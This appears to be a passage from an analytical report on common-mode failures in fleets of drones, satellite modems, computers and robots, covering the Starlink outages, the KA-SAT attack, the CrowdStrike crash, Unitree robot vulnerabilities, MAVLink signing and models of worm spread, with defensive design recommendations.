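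In July a drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat, from its appearance, as Saronic's Corsair and the other as BlackSea's GARC, the model that Manson names in the June accident. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of those suppliers, L3Harris, but did not publicly explain the cause. No published account links the collision to Starlink.

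Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argued in Marine Link that Starlink's near-global coverage is worth the risk of an outage. He is probably right on average, since an outage of two and a half hours is only 0.03% of a year. But an outage is a common-mode failure, so the operator loses contact with all 24 boats at once.

### What a second link is worth

A second link greatly reduces the time a vehicle is cut off if it fails independently of the first. If each link is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, both are down together 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

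The multiplication works only if the links fail independently. If both rely on the same ground software, and that software causes all their downtime, they always fail together and both are down 1% of the time. Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If a share *s* of each link's downtime comes from a common cause, both are down for roughly 0.01*s* + (0.01(1 − *s*))² of the time.

| Share of downtime from a common cause | Both links down | Time per year |
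|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 hours |
| All | 1% | 88 hours |

If only a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, the operator loses both links for about eleven times as long as the simple multiplication predicts. The common cause may be on the boat itself, such as a battery that powers both radios or a program that switches between them.

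ThousandEyes advises combining satellite service with fibre, mobile-phone or other connections that do not share its control plane. A boat far from shore can't use fibre or a phone mast, so its choices are another company's satellites or a slow long-distance radio. The radio can still carry positions and a stop order, which need little capacity. A satellite system of the Pentagon's own would take longer, since the department averages ten years to acquire and deliver a new system, according to the GAO.

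### Ukraine's list of approved terminals

Russian forces were using Starlink too, although US sanctions forbid its sale to Russia. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, explained in his ministry's *Ukraine rolls out Starlink terminal verification to counter russian aerial terror* that Russian drones with terminals flew low, resisted jamming and let their operators steer them in real time over long distances. Ukraine therefore adopted a "whitelist", under which only verified and registered terminals would work in the country.

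Owners submit the numbers that identify the dish and the customer account. In the army, communications officers enter them in DELTA, a military computer system, according to *Countering russian drones* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. SpaceX's network then connects only the terminals on the list, so a Russian unit can have an undamaged dish with a clear view of the sky and still get no service.

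SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February 2026. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* that Beskrestnov, Fedorov's radio adviser, claimed Russian command had collapsed. One pro-Kremlin blogger conceded that Russian troops had no alternative for the moment, while another insisted that their radios still worked. OSW (2026) said only that the cut-off had contributed to worse Russian communications, which is probably more accurate than Beskrestnov's claim.

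The list cannot show who is holding a terminal, so if Russian soldiers capture an approved dish, it will keep working until somebody reports the loss. A second restriction partly reduces this risk. Approved terminals work only when they are stationary or moving slowly, according to the ministry's instructions in *Starlink registration*, so a captured dish is of little use on an attack drone. The same limit would ground Ukraine's own Starlink drones, so these presumably need an exemption, which SpaceX has to apply.

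Mistakes in the list cut off friendly units. According to Kent and colleagues, Ukrainian officer Tetiana Chornovol said the shutdown left two of her combat positions without communication until her unit brought in another system. Beskrestnov said in UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* that the problems affected troops who had been slow to submit details of privately owned terminals. OSW cites his view that Ukrainian forces had no serious problems overall. These accounts can both be true, because even a small share of errors can affect many people. If 1% of 50,000 terminals were missing from the list or had a mistyped number, 500 would lose service at once.

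Delays in updating the list do similar damage. At first the list updated once a day, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told owners to allow up to 48 hours, so a unit that replaced a destroyed dish might wait two days for the new one to work. The ministry said it was working on real-time registration. SpaceX could also run a new list for a few days without enforcing it, so that Ukraine could trace the owners of active terminals that the list would block, but the Russians would keep their service during those days.

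### When the supplier decides

SpaceX can also cut off a properly registered unit. In 2022 Musk ordered SpaceX to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, according to a Reuters report cited by Polskie Radio.

Ukraine faced the problem again on the night of 14 October 2026, when SpaceX restricted some Ukrainian accounts without warning and at the request of the White House, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reported that Beskrestnov and Serhii Sternenko, a former adviser to the defence ministry, said this slowed the drones that rely on Starlink. Ukraine had earlier sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink for defence on Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink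 on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. In *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, Khimich (2026) expected no quick settlement.

A crew whose dish stops working may not be able to tell a software failure from a deliberate restriction, but the difference is important to fleet planners. The timing of a software fault is unrelated to the battle, whereas a supplier or government can cut service to one region on the day of an offensive, so average downtime is a poor measure of the risk. SpaceX also has its own interests, and warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus that providing communications in conflict zones may expose it to retaliation from foreign governments.

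A contract that requires notice before any restriction would give commanders time to bring drones home, although it may not bind a government. Renting a second network from another American company protects against a bug in SpaceX's software, but perhaps not against a request from the White House. Protecting against such a request requires a second supplier that answers to a different government.

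### What a vehicle should do when the link fails

However the link fails, the vehicle has to do something next. Its owner can choose among four basic lost-link behaviours.

| Behaviour | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A boat in open, empty water | In a shipping lane; an aeroplane cannot stop, and a hovering drone soon runs out of battery |
| Return | A drone with enough battery and a clear route | When the route is blocked, the position is false or an enemy follows it home |
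| Continue | A survey or supply run on a fixed route | When people or other vehicles move into the way, or the operator needs to cancel an attack |
| Disable itself | A machine about to fall into enemy hands | Over a crowd, or during an outage that would have ended by itself |

A boat that stops when it loses its link becomes an obstacle to the boats behind it, as the boat in the July collision did after stalling for another reason. If it instead kept going at 20 knots, it would have covered 50 nautical miles (93 km) during the two and a half hours of the July outage, with nobody able to redirect it.

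Returning is often the safest response when a single aircraft loses its link. But if 24 boats lose contact together and all head for the same harbour entrance, they create a traffic jam. Giving each boat its own route and a separate waiting point offshore would avoid this.

Self-disabling protects the keys and software on board from capture, but the result depends heavily on how long the boat waits before disabling itself. If the Navy's boats had been set to sink themselves after 30 minutes without contact, the August outage would have destroyed all two dozen. Reuters reports that the boats the Navy wants can cost up to a few million dollars each. An owner could instead have the boat erase its keys and shut down its engine, which would prevent some of the harm of capture and leave a boat to recover.

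A vehicle can also go through several of these behaviours in sequence. A survey boat might hold its position for ten minutes, go to its waiting point if the link is still down, and shut off its engine only if it is about to cross a boundary. An armed boat might abandon its attack at once and then follow the same steps. The operator has to choose the sequence before launch, because the right one depends on the cargo, the place and the likely length of an outage.

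Operators also need a plan for when the link returns. ThousandEyes found that after the July outage, terminals reconnected gradually and in no clear regional order. An operator who orders a fleet to resume as soon as the first boats reappear may set half of it moving while the other half is still following its lost-link behaviour. It is safer to keep the fleet waiting until every boat has reported its position or the operator knows where the missing ones should be.

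## KA-SAT and CrowdStrike: one management channel that reaches every device

After the Starlink outage of July 2025, the terminals reconnected within hours because they were undamaged. Harm done through a management channel can last much longer because the channel can change the devices themselves, including the parts they need to receive a fix. In February 2022 an intruder used such a channel to disable tens of thousands of KA-SAT satellite modems across Europe. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million computers through its own management channel.

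### KA-SAT, February 2022

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat owned it, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, still ran the ground equipment for Viasat. On 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers tried to log in to a VPN at a management centre in Turin, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. A VPN is an encrypted connection that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. The first attempts failed, but hours later they found a login that worked, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*.

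Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) attributes the intrusion to a misconfigured VPN appliance. From the VPN, the intruder moved through Viasat's trusted management network to the segment that controlled the modems, and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data in flash memory that the modems needed to join the network.

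The largest losses began at about 04:15 UTC on 24 February and lasted about 45 minutes. The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems out of 110,000 to 120,000, according to CyberScoop, or 33% to 41%. The hackers also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so healthy modems that dropped off the network could not reconnect.

Viasat's 2022 report found no evidence that the attacker had used the normal process for distributing software. But in 2023 its security chief, Mark Colaluca, described the hackers reaching a server that delivered software updates to the modems, according to The Record. They may have used the server without going through the normal process. Colaluca also said Viasat still did not know how the hackers had first got into the VPN. He ruled out default passwords and previously unknown software flaws, and said the company had considered whether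 an insider was involved.

The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* described Russian responsibility as "almost certain" and the Ukrainian military as the likely main target. According to US Secretary of State Blinken's *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (2022), Russia wanted to disrupt Ukrainian command and control during the invasion.

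Germany's wind turbines were probably not a target. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. The manufacturer Enercon lost most of its remote access to 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to a company statement on Evwind. Enercon said the turbines kept generating in automatic mode, although The Record describes the incident as a malfunction. If a turbine developed a fault, a technician had to reset it on site. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output, presumably because they used a separate connection.

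Repairs took weeks. By 22 March, Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms, while 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, 1,217 were reconnected, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Technicians replaced the modems on site or fitted mobile-phone connections. Enercon complained that many wind farms had no backup link, and began preparing kits to add one.

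Viasat said that a factory reset would fully restore a modem, but the UK government quoted the company as saying that the terminals "cannot be repaired". The difference mattered little to most customers, because a modem that can't join the network can't receive a repair through it, so somebody has to handle each one. Viasat updated some modems over the air, but it also shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in the first five weeks because that was quicker.

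### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an intrusion. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company sent new detection rules to its customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew them at 05:27. In those 78 minutes the rules reached 8.5 million devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines and other companies that run critical services.

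CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A rule of this type could test 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but the Falcon program supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as rules accepted any value in the 21st place, because Falcon then never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read a 21st item and accessed memory beyond the end of the list. An ordinary program that does this usually crashes alone, but Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed.

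CrowdStrike had shipped the mismatch on 28 February, 142 days earlier, and several checks had missed it. In the automated tests, every rule accepted any value in the 21st place. The rules that CrowdStrike released to customers in March and April did too, and they worked. A separate program, the validator, checked each new rule before release, but it was based on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 inputs. None of these checks could detect the missing input, so passing all of them was hardly better evidence than passing one. This common-mode failure among the checks led to a common-mode failure among the computers.

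CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered the detection rules, which the company classed as configuration data rather than code and wanted to deliver quickly enough to catch new attacks. A drone maker could easily make the same distinction and exempt a map of forbidden airspace from these protections because it is data, even though an error in the map could ground every drone that loads it.

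Withdrawing the rules protected computers that had not yet received them, but helped much less with those that had already crashed. Falcon starts early, before malicious software can, so a computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. The fix was to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that staff had to do this on each computer separately unless they could automate it. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and released a USB repair tool, SecurityWeek reported. If each repair took a technician 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million computers would take more than 2 million hours.

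More than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors (its name for the Falcon program on each machine) were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back online by each date must have been lower.

### Why stronger encryption would not have helped

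The modems and the computers obeyed the management channel, as their makers had designed them to. Stronger encryption on the satellite link would not have stopped the intruder's commands. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* describes how the company protects its rule files from tampering, but this one arrived exactly as CrowdStrike had sent it.

A separate management network would have made the KA-SAT intruder's task harder. An owner can put the servers that issue destructive commands on a separate network that staff can enter only from a few computers and with a second proof of identity. An intruder with only a stolen VPN login could then reach the office systems but not the modems.

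Dividing the fleet also helps. The KA-SAT attack affected a consumer part of the network that Skylogic ran, while government users whom Viasat managed directly on the same satellite kept their service. If an owner divides 1,000,000 devices into ten equal groups, each with its own servers and logins, an attacker who steals one login can reach only 100,000 of them. However, engineers who maintain all ten groups will want one login for everything, and they may eventually get it, which would again let a single stolen login reach the whole fleet.

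Signing updates and commands adds protection if the intruder can't reach the signing key. If a modem refuses to rewrite its memory without a valid signature, and the owner keeps the key offline, an intruder who controls the management server can block genuine commands but cannot forge new ones. Viasat's report does not explain how its modems checked commands, so it is hard to judge whether signing would have stopped the attack. Signing would not have stopped the CrowdStrike crash, since the company would have signed the faulty rules itself.

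Some of the repairs were more basic. Colaluca said better "hygiene" could probably have prevented the less sophisticated part of the KA-SAT attack, and Viasat moved the service to new infrastructure afterwards. CrowdStrike corrected the miscount, made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests that require a particular value in every field.

### Approval by several key holders

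An owner can also require several people to approve any command that affects the whole fleet. Each signs with a separate key, and the devices carry out the command only if enough valid signatures arrive together.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each of five keys, independently of the others. If any three signatures are enough, the thief needs at least three keys. The chance of stealing exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five. Adding the chances of stealing four and five brings the total to about 0.12%. A fleet that depends on a single key has a 5% risk, about 43 times as high.

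Requiring more signatures makes theft less likely to succeed, but also makes a genuine command harder to issue. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that each key holder has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable when the owner needs a signature.

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that a thief can forge approval | Chance that the owner cannot approve |
|---|---|---|
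| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys is a reasonable compromise on these numbers. Having five keys when any one is enough is worse than having a single key, because a thief has five chances to steal one.

The calculation depends heavily on the thefts being independent. If all five people keep their keys on the same model of laptop, a single flaw may expose every key. A 1% chance of this raises the total risk from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The owner can reduce the risk by keeping the keys on different kinds of hardware and in different buildings, and perhaps by giving one to a person outside the company.

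Key holders also need a trustworthy way to see what they are approving. If they all read the command on a screen the intruder controls, they may sign something different from what they see. Their approval is a poor defence against honest mistakes, too. Three CrowdStrike managers would presumably have approved the 19 July rules, because the rules had passed the validator.

### Staged release

For mistakes of that kind, staged release is the better protection. The owner sends an update to a small group first, checks that those devices still work, and then sends it to more. In a fleet of 1,000,000, a first stage of 0.1% exposes 1,000 devices, and if they fail, the owner can stop before the update reaches the other 999,000.

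The wait between rollout stages has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem and react. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its rules while computers crashed worldwide, so stages ten minutes apart would have helped little. A wait of several hours would probably have confined the fault to the first group, because computers crashed soon after receiving the rules.

A staged rollout can miss a fault that appears later. For example, the owner of a million devices might update 1,000 immediately, 10,000 in total after 24 hours, 100,000 after 48 hours, and all of them after 72 hours.

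| Time from installation to failure | Devices with the update when the first 1,000 fail |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1,000 |
| 30 hours | 10,000 |
| 60 hours | 100,000 |
| 90 hours | 1,000,000 |

Even in the last row, the owner may save most of the fleet. The devices in the second stage installed the update 24 hours after the first group, so they will fail 24 hours later. If the owner can correct them within that day, only the first 1,000 fail. But if the fault depends on the calendar, such as the first day of a month, every device with the update fails at the same moment, without warning.

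The first group must also resemble the rest of the fleet. Suppose 2,000 of the million drones have an older radio and an update disables only those. A random first group of 1,000 would include two of them on average, and none about 14% of the time. The owner might blame two failures on bad batteries. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity agency, advises makers to consider differences in hardware, firmware, settings, connection quality and geography as well as the number of devices. A drone maker can include every radio and battery type in the first group, along with some drones working in the cold.

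Since the crash, staged release has become more than advice for security companies that work with Microsoft. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires those in its partner programme to commit to gradual updates and to testing how they respond to incidents. CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, also proposed additions to its catalogue of security controls, dealing with patches and updates, in *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment*. The finished revision covers secure deployment, monitoring and resilience, according to Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch, update security*. That December NIST published draft guidance for software makers, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), which it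 planned to finish by 31 March 2026. The guidance can also apply to machines that act in the physical world, and it recommends staged releases with built-in waiting times. These are recommendations, so the draft does not show that any drone maker follows them.

None of this slows an intruder who can command the management server to skip the stages. The KA-SAT commands went to many modems at once. The devices themselves have to enforce the delay to limit an attack. For example, each drone might wait a random time of up to 24 hours before obeying any command to rewrite its memory. An attack on a million drones would then disable about 42,000 an hour, which gives staff time to notice and cancel it. The same delay would hold up an urgent security fix, and CISA advises makers to decide in advance how fast such fixes should go out.

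### Automatic return to a working version

A device can repair itself without waiting for a technician if it keeps two copies of its software and installs each update over only one of them. After the device restarts, the new version has a few minutes to pass checks, such as reaching the management server and reading the device's sensors. If it fails, or the device crashes several times in a row, a small separate program restores the old copy. No remote command should be able to change that program or erase the old copy.

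A mechanism like this could have saved many of CrowdStrike's customers a visit from a technician if it had covered the detection rules as well as the program. A modem that kept a protected copy of its factory settings might also have recovered from the KA-SAT attacker's commands, once Viasat had removed the intruder. NIST's draft includes this idea, with devices automatically returning to their last working configuration after a failed update.

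A drone can't safely restart its flight software in the air to fall back to an old version, so it should install updates only on the ground. Falling back may also restore security flaws that a newer version fixed, and an intruder who can force a device to do so can exploit them. The device can store a minimum version number and reject anything older, but the owner should not raise that number until the new version has worked reliably across the fleet.

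Microsoft (2024) announced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators remotely send a targeted fix to a computer that cannot start. This would have been very useful during the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. It is also a new management channel that reaches computers before most of their software is running, so its keys need at least as much protection as those of the channel whose failures it repairs.

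### An emergency stop is also a way to disable the fleet

The owner of a fleet of armed drones would want to be able to stop all of them if an intruder took control or a bad update made them attack the wrong targets. But in the KA-SAT attack, outsiders in effect used a fleet-wide stop. An enemy who obtained the drones' stop key could likewise disable all of them at once.

For software rollouts, CISA recommends "an emergency stop button to halt the rollout", which is much safer to build than a button that stops the devices themselves. If someone misuses the rollout button, the devices keep running their old software, and the worst result is usually a late security fix. Misuse of a button that stops the devices can leave an army without drones during an attack or strand thousands of robotaxis in traffic.

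Requiring three signatures makes the stop command harder for a thief to misuse but slower to send. If it takes 20 minutes to reach three key holders, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 33 km before the order goes out. Letting any one of the five key holders stop the fleet alone saves that time, but under the earlier assumptions a thief then has a 22.6% chance of getting a usable key.

The owner can divide the stop into several orders instead of choosing a single point on that scale. Any one key holder might be able to pause 10,000 drones for ten minutes, during which airborne drones would circle or return to a safe area. Pausing the entire fleet might take two signatures, and disabling it permanently might take four. Each drone would also limit how many pauses it accepts from the same key in a day, so that someone with a stolen key couldn't keep renewing a ten-minute pause. This arrangement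 allows a quick response to a real emergency, at some risk of a small false stop. It still works badly if all million drones go wrong at once and only one key holder is awake, because pausing the entire fleet takes two signatures.

What a device does when told to stop is just as important. Enercon's turbines kept producing electricity after losing the link to their maker because they could regulate themselves. Had Enercon programmed them to shut down whenever that link failed, the attack on KA-SAT would have taken up to 11 gigawatts off the grid. But if a machine keeps running when its management channel fails, its owner can't stop it through that channel.

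Permission that expires unless the owner renews it has a similar weakness, because an enemy can stop the drones by blocking renewals, without stealing any key. The flood of requests against Viasat's servers would have been enough to do this. If permission lasted one hour, even the accidental Starlink outage would have stopped every drone that relied on Starlink for renewal.

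## Unitree robots and the MAVLink protocol: one flaw in every copy

An attacker can reach a whole fleet without touching its management channel if every device has the same flaw and can exchange messages with its neighbours. The attacker takes over one device and uses it to attack the next. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine in this way. In September 2025, two security researchers described how one might spread among walking robots.

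### The shared flaw in Unitree's robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots that are cheap enough for many universities to buy. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range of a Unitree robot take complete control of it. The flaw affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) also lists the humanoid R1.

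The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that a new owner uses to put the robot on Wi-Fi. Unitree had built the same secret key into every robot, so the key from one worked on all of them. The robot also passed the settings it received to its operating system without checking them, and the operating system could run part of that text as a command with full administrator rights. Engineers call this weakness command injection. The usual fix is to treat such text strictly as data and to give the set-up program only the rights it needs.

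Buying a mixture of Unitree's models would not have helped. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's list of known software flaws, traces the firmware (built-in software) of every Unitree model to a single codebase. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the disclosure by the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, describes every Go2, G1, H1 and B2 with current firmware as vulnerable, although it lists tested versions only for the Go2 and G1.

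Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors nevertheless call the G1's security architecture the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the robot as having no secrets built into its software, which seems to conflict with the shared key they report.

### What they demonstrated

The demonstration Makris and Finisterre published only made a robot restart. An attacker with administrator rights can do far more, so their claim of complete control was a small inference. Their claim that one infected robot could find and infect others nearby was a larger inference, and IEEE Spectrum mentions no test of it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a 2026 survey, says the flaw "could potentially become wormable".

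Later demonstrations make the claim more credible. At GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, a compromised robot infected another over a short-range wireless link, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two new flaws in the G1 and used one infected G1 to attack another. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a security researcher taking over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and making it walk towards the reporter while swinging its fist, though nothing spread from that robot.

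Laflamme's test showed that an attack can jump from one robot to another, but it involved only two robots in one room (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). We can infer very little from it about how far a worm would spread in a warehouse with 50 robots, and no published account describes an attack of this kind outside a test.

### Unitree's repairs

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to AHA!, and then stopped answering. On 29 September, nine days after the flaw became public, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. AHA! checked again on 7 October and found that recent updates did not fix the flaw. Both statements may be true, since Unitree may not yet have released the fixes it had completed.

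Owners could do little in the meantime. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised them to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off. But he added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which is hardly practical for an ordinary buyer. Makris was particularly worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and, he said, had ignored his warning.

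The robots' intended users are part of the explanation. About 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024, a robotics engineer told Qiao, and they often came with remote login and direct motor control switched on for developers. Carmakers usually turn such functions off before a sale. Unitree set up a security department only in the second half of 2025.

Unitree responded much better to Laflamme. By then each G1 had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service gave any robot's key to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme reported this in May 2026. By 6 August Unitree had added an ownership check and paid him $5,000, and he described the cooperation as close to ideal.

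The firmware took longer to fix. Nobody had publicly confirmed a corrected version when Laflamme published on 27 August, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), from the Russian security magazine Xakep, adds that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not announced which public versions contained them. Until owners install those patches, an attacker who already holds a robot's key or gets into its owner's account can still use the flaws.

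Laflamme attacked firmware versions 1.4.5 and later, and the last G1 version that AHA! tested in 2025 was 1.4.4. Unitree probably replaced the shared key around version 1.4.5, which closed one route of attack but left other mistakes in the same Bluetooth software.

Researchers from the security company Darknavy took control of a G1 through the unencrypted radio link to its handheld controller. Unitree told them that only the next generation of hardware could fix this, according to heise's *39C3*. The researchers put G1 sales at more than 50,000. If that is right, tens of thousands of robots will keep the weakness for as long as they are in use.

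### The robot vacuums that one owner could reach

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers, then wrote his own program to do the same. He found that he could also access other people's vacuums, as Lichtenberg (2026) confirms in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. DroneXL (2026) reports that he could access roughly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and view floor plans of strangers' homes.

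The vacuums all exchanged messages with DJI through one central service. That service checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but did not limit him to messages from his own vacuum, so he could receive messages from the others without infecting any of them. DJI had implemented authentication, which establishes who someone is, but not authorisation, which determines what that person may do. Unitree made much the same mistake with its cloud keys.

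A central weakness exposes every device immediately, without a worm and regardless of the distance between devices. But it is also easier to repair. DJI could protect all 7,000 vacuums by adding the missing check on its own servers, whereas Unitree had to get new firmware onto each robot. Even so, TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that DJI had not fully fixed the flaws.

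### MAVLink and its optional signatures

Many drones from different makers share a message format called MAVLink. PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilot programs, use it, as do some commercial and military drones. MAVLink messages carry routes, settings and orders such as "take off" or "fly to this point" to the drone, which sends back its position, battery level and current mode. Each message ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. The checksum catches radio errors but not forgeries, because a forger can calculate it too.

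MAVLink 2 lets the owner turn on message signing. The sender computes a signature from the message, the time and a secret key, and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and rejects the message if the signatures differ or if the time is earlier than that of the last message it accepted.

The sender and receiver share one key, so a captured drone holds a key that can sign orders. Public-key signatures, which protect software updates, avoid this because the device stores only the key for verifying them.

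Signing also leaves the message readable to anyone with a radio, because MAVLink does not encrypt its messages. It authenticates them only if the owner has turned signing on. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) therefore overstates MAVLink's security when it gives the protocol as an example of one that provides both confidentiality and authentication.

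Owners have understandable reasons to leave signing off. Equipment that uses only the first version of MAVLink cannot sign at all. Every control station and onboard computer that sends orders needs the right key, and a drone with a wrong key will ignore its real owner's orders, possibly in mid-air. Signing also adds 13 bytes to each message. The "I am still here" message that a drone typically sends every second grows by 62%, from 21 bytes to 34, which is noticeable on a slow radio link. A hobbyist with one drone in an empty field may sensibly leave signing off. An owner of 10,000 drones has much more to lose from a forged order, but must also manage 10,000 keys to use signing.

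Signing messages does not help once an attacker has compromised a drone, because the drone signs the attacker's messages with its genuine key. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk in which the security researcher Nick Aleks explored this problem. Aleks infects one drone and uses the trust it already has to attack other drones or the control station.

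The control station is the more valuable target because an attacker who controls it can send orders through it to the entire fleet. Its software reads reports from every drone, and a mistake in how it reads them could let one infected drone take over the station. Laskov gives no figures for how many drones Aleks tested or how often the attack worked, so his summary supports the idea but doesn't show how practical the attack is. The defence is to treat drones' reports as untrusted and to keep the program that reads them separate from the one that sends orders.

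In *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) list the spread of compromise from drone to drone among the main threats to swarms. They add that the links between drones change so often that defenders struggle to trace where an attack began.

### How fast a worm could spread

The simplest model of a worm comes from the study of epidemics:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

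Here *N* is the number of devices, *I* is the number infected, and dI/dt is how fast that number grows. At the start, each infected device infects β others per hour. The term in brackets is the share of the fleet not yet infected, and it slows the growth later, when most attempts hit devices that already have the worm.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000,000 devices, one of them is infected, and the number of infections at first doubles every hour. Then β is ln 2, or about 0.69 per hour. The worm reaches half the fleet after ln(999,999)/0.69, which is about 20 hours.

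| Hours since the first infection | Infected devices | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,020 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 31,700 | 3% |
| 18 | 208,000 | 21% |
| 20 | 512,000 | 51% |
| 24 | 944,000 | 94% |

For most of the first day, almost nothing seems wrong. If the owner notices the worm when 1% of the devices are infected, 13 hours have already passed and fewer than seven remain before half the fleet is infected. In a smaller fleet of 100,000 devices, the worm would reach half of them only 3.3 hours sooner.

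This model assumes that nobody cleans infected devices. If staff do, the important number is R0, the number of others that each infected device infects early in an outbreak, before staff take it offline. A device that infects 0.69 others per hour and stays active for 5.8 hours has an R0 of 4.

If some devices in the fleet are immune, for instance because they are patched, some of those four attempts fail. With three quarters immune, each infected device infects only one other on average, and the outbreak stops growing. In general, the share that has to be immune is 1 − 1/R0.

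| R0 | Immune share needed to stop growth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

Finding infected devices faster therefore reduces the number that need a patch. If staff took each one offline after 2.9 hours instead of 5.8, R0 would fall to 2 and half the fleet could remain unpatched. An attacker could still compromise those unpatched devices directly.

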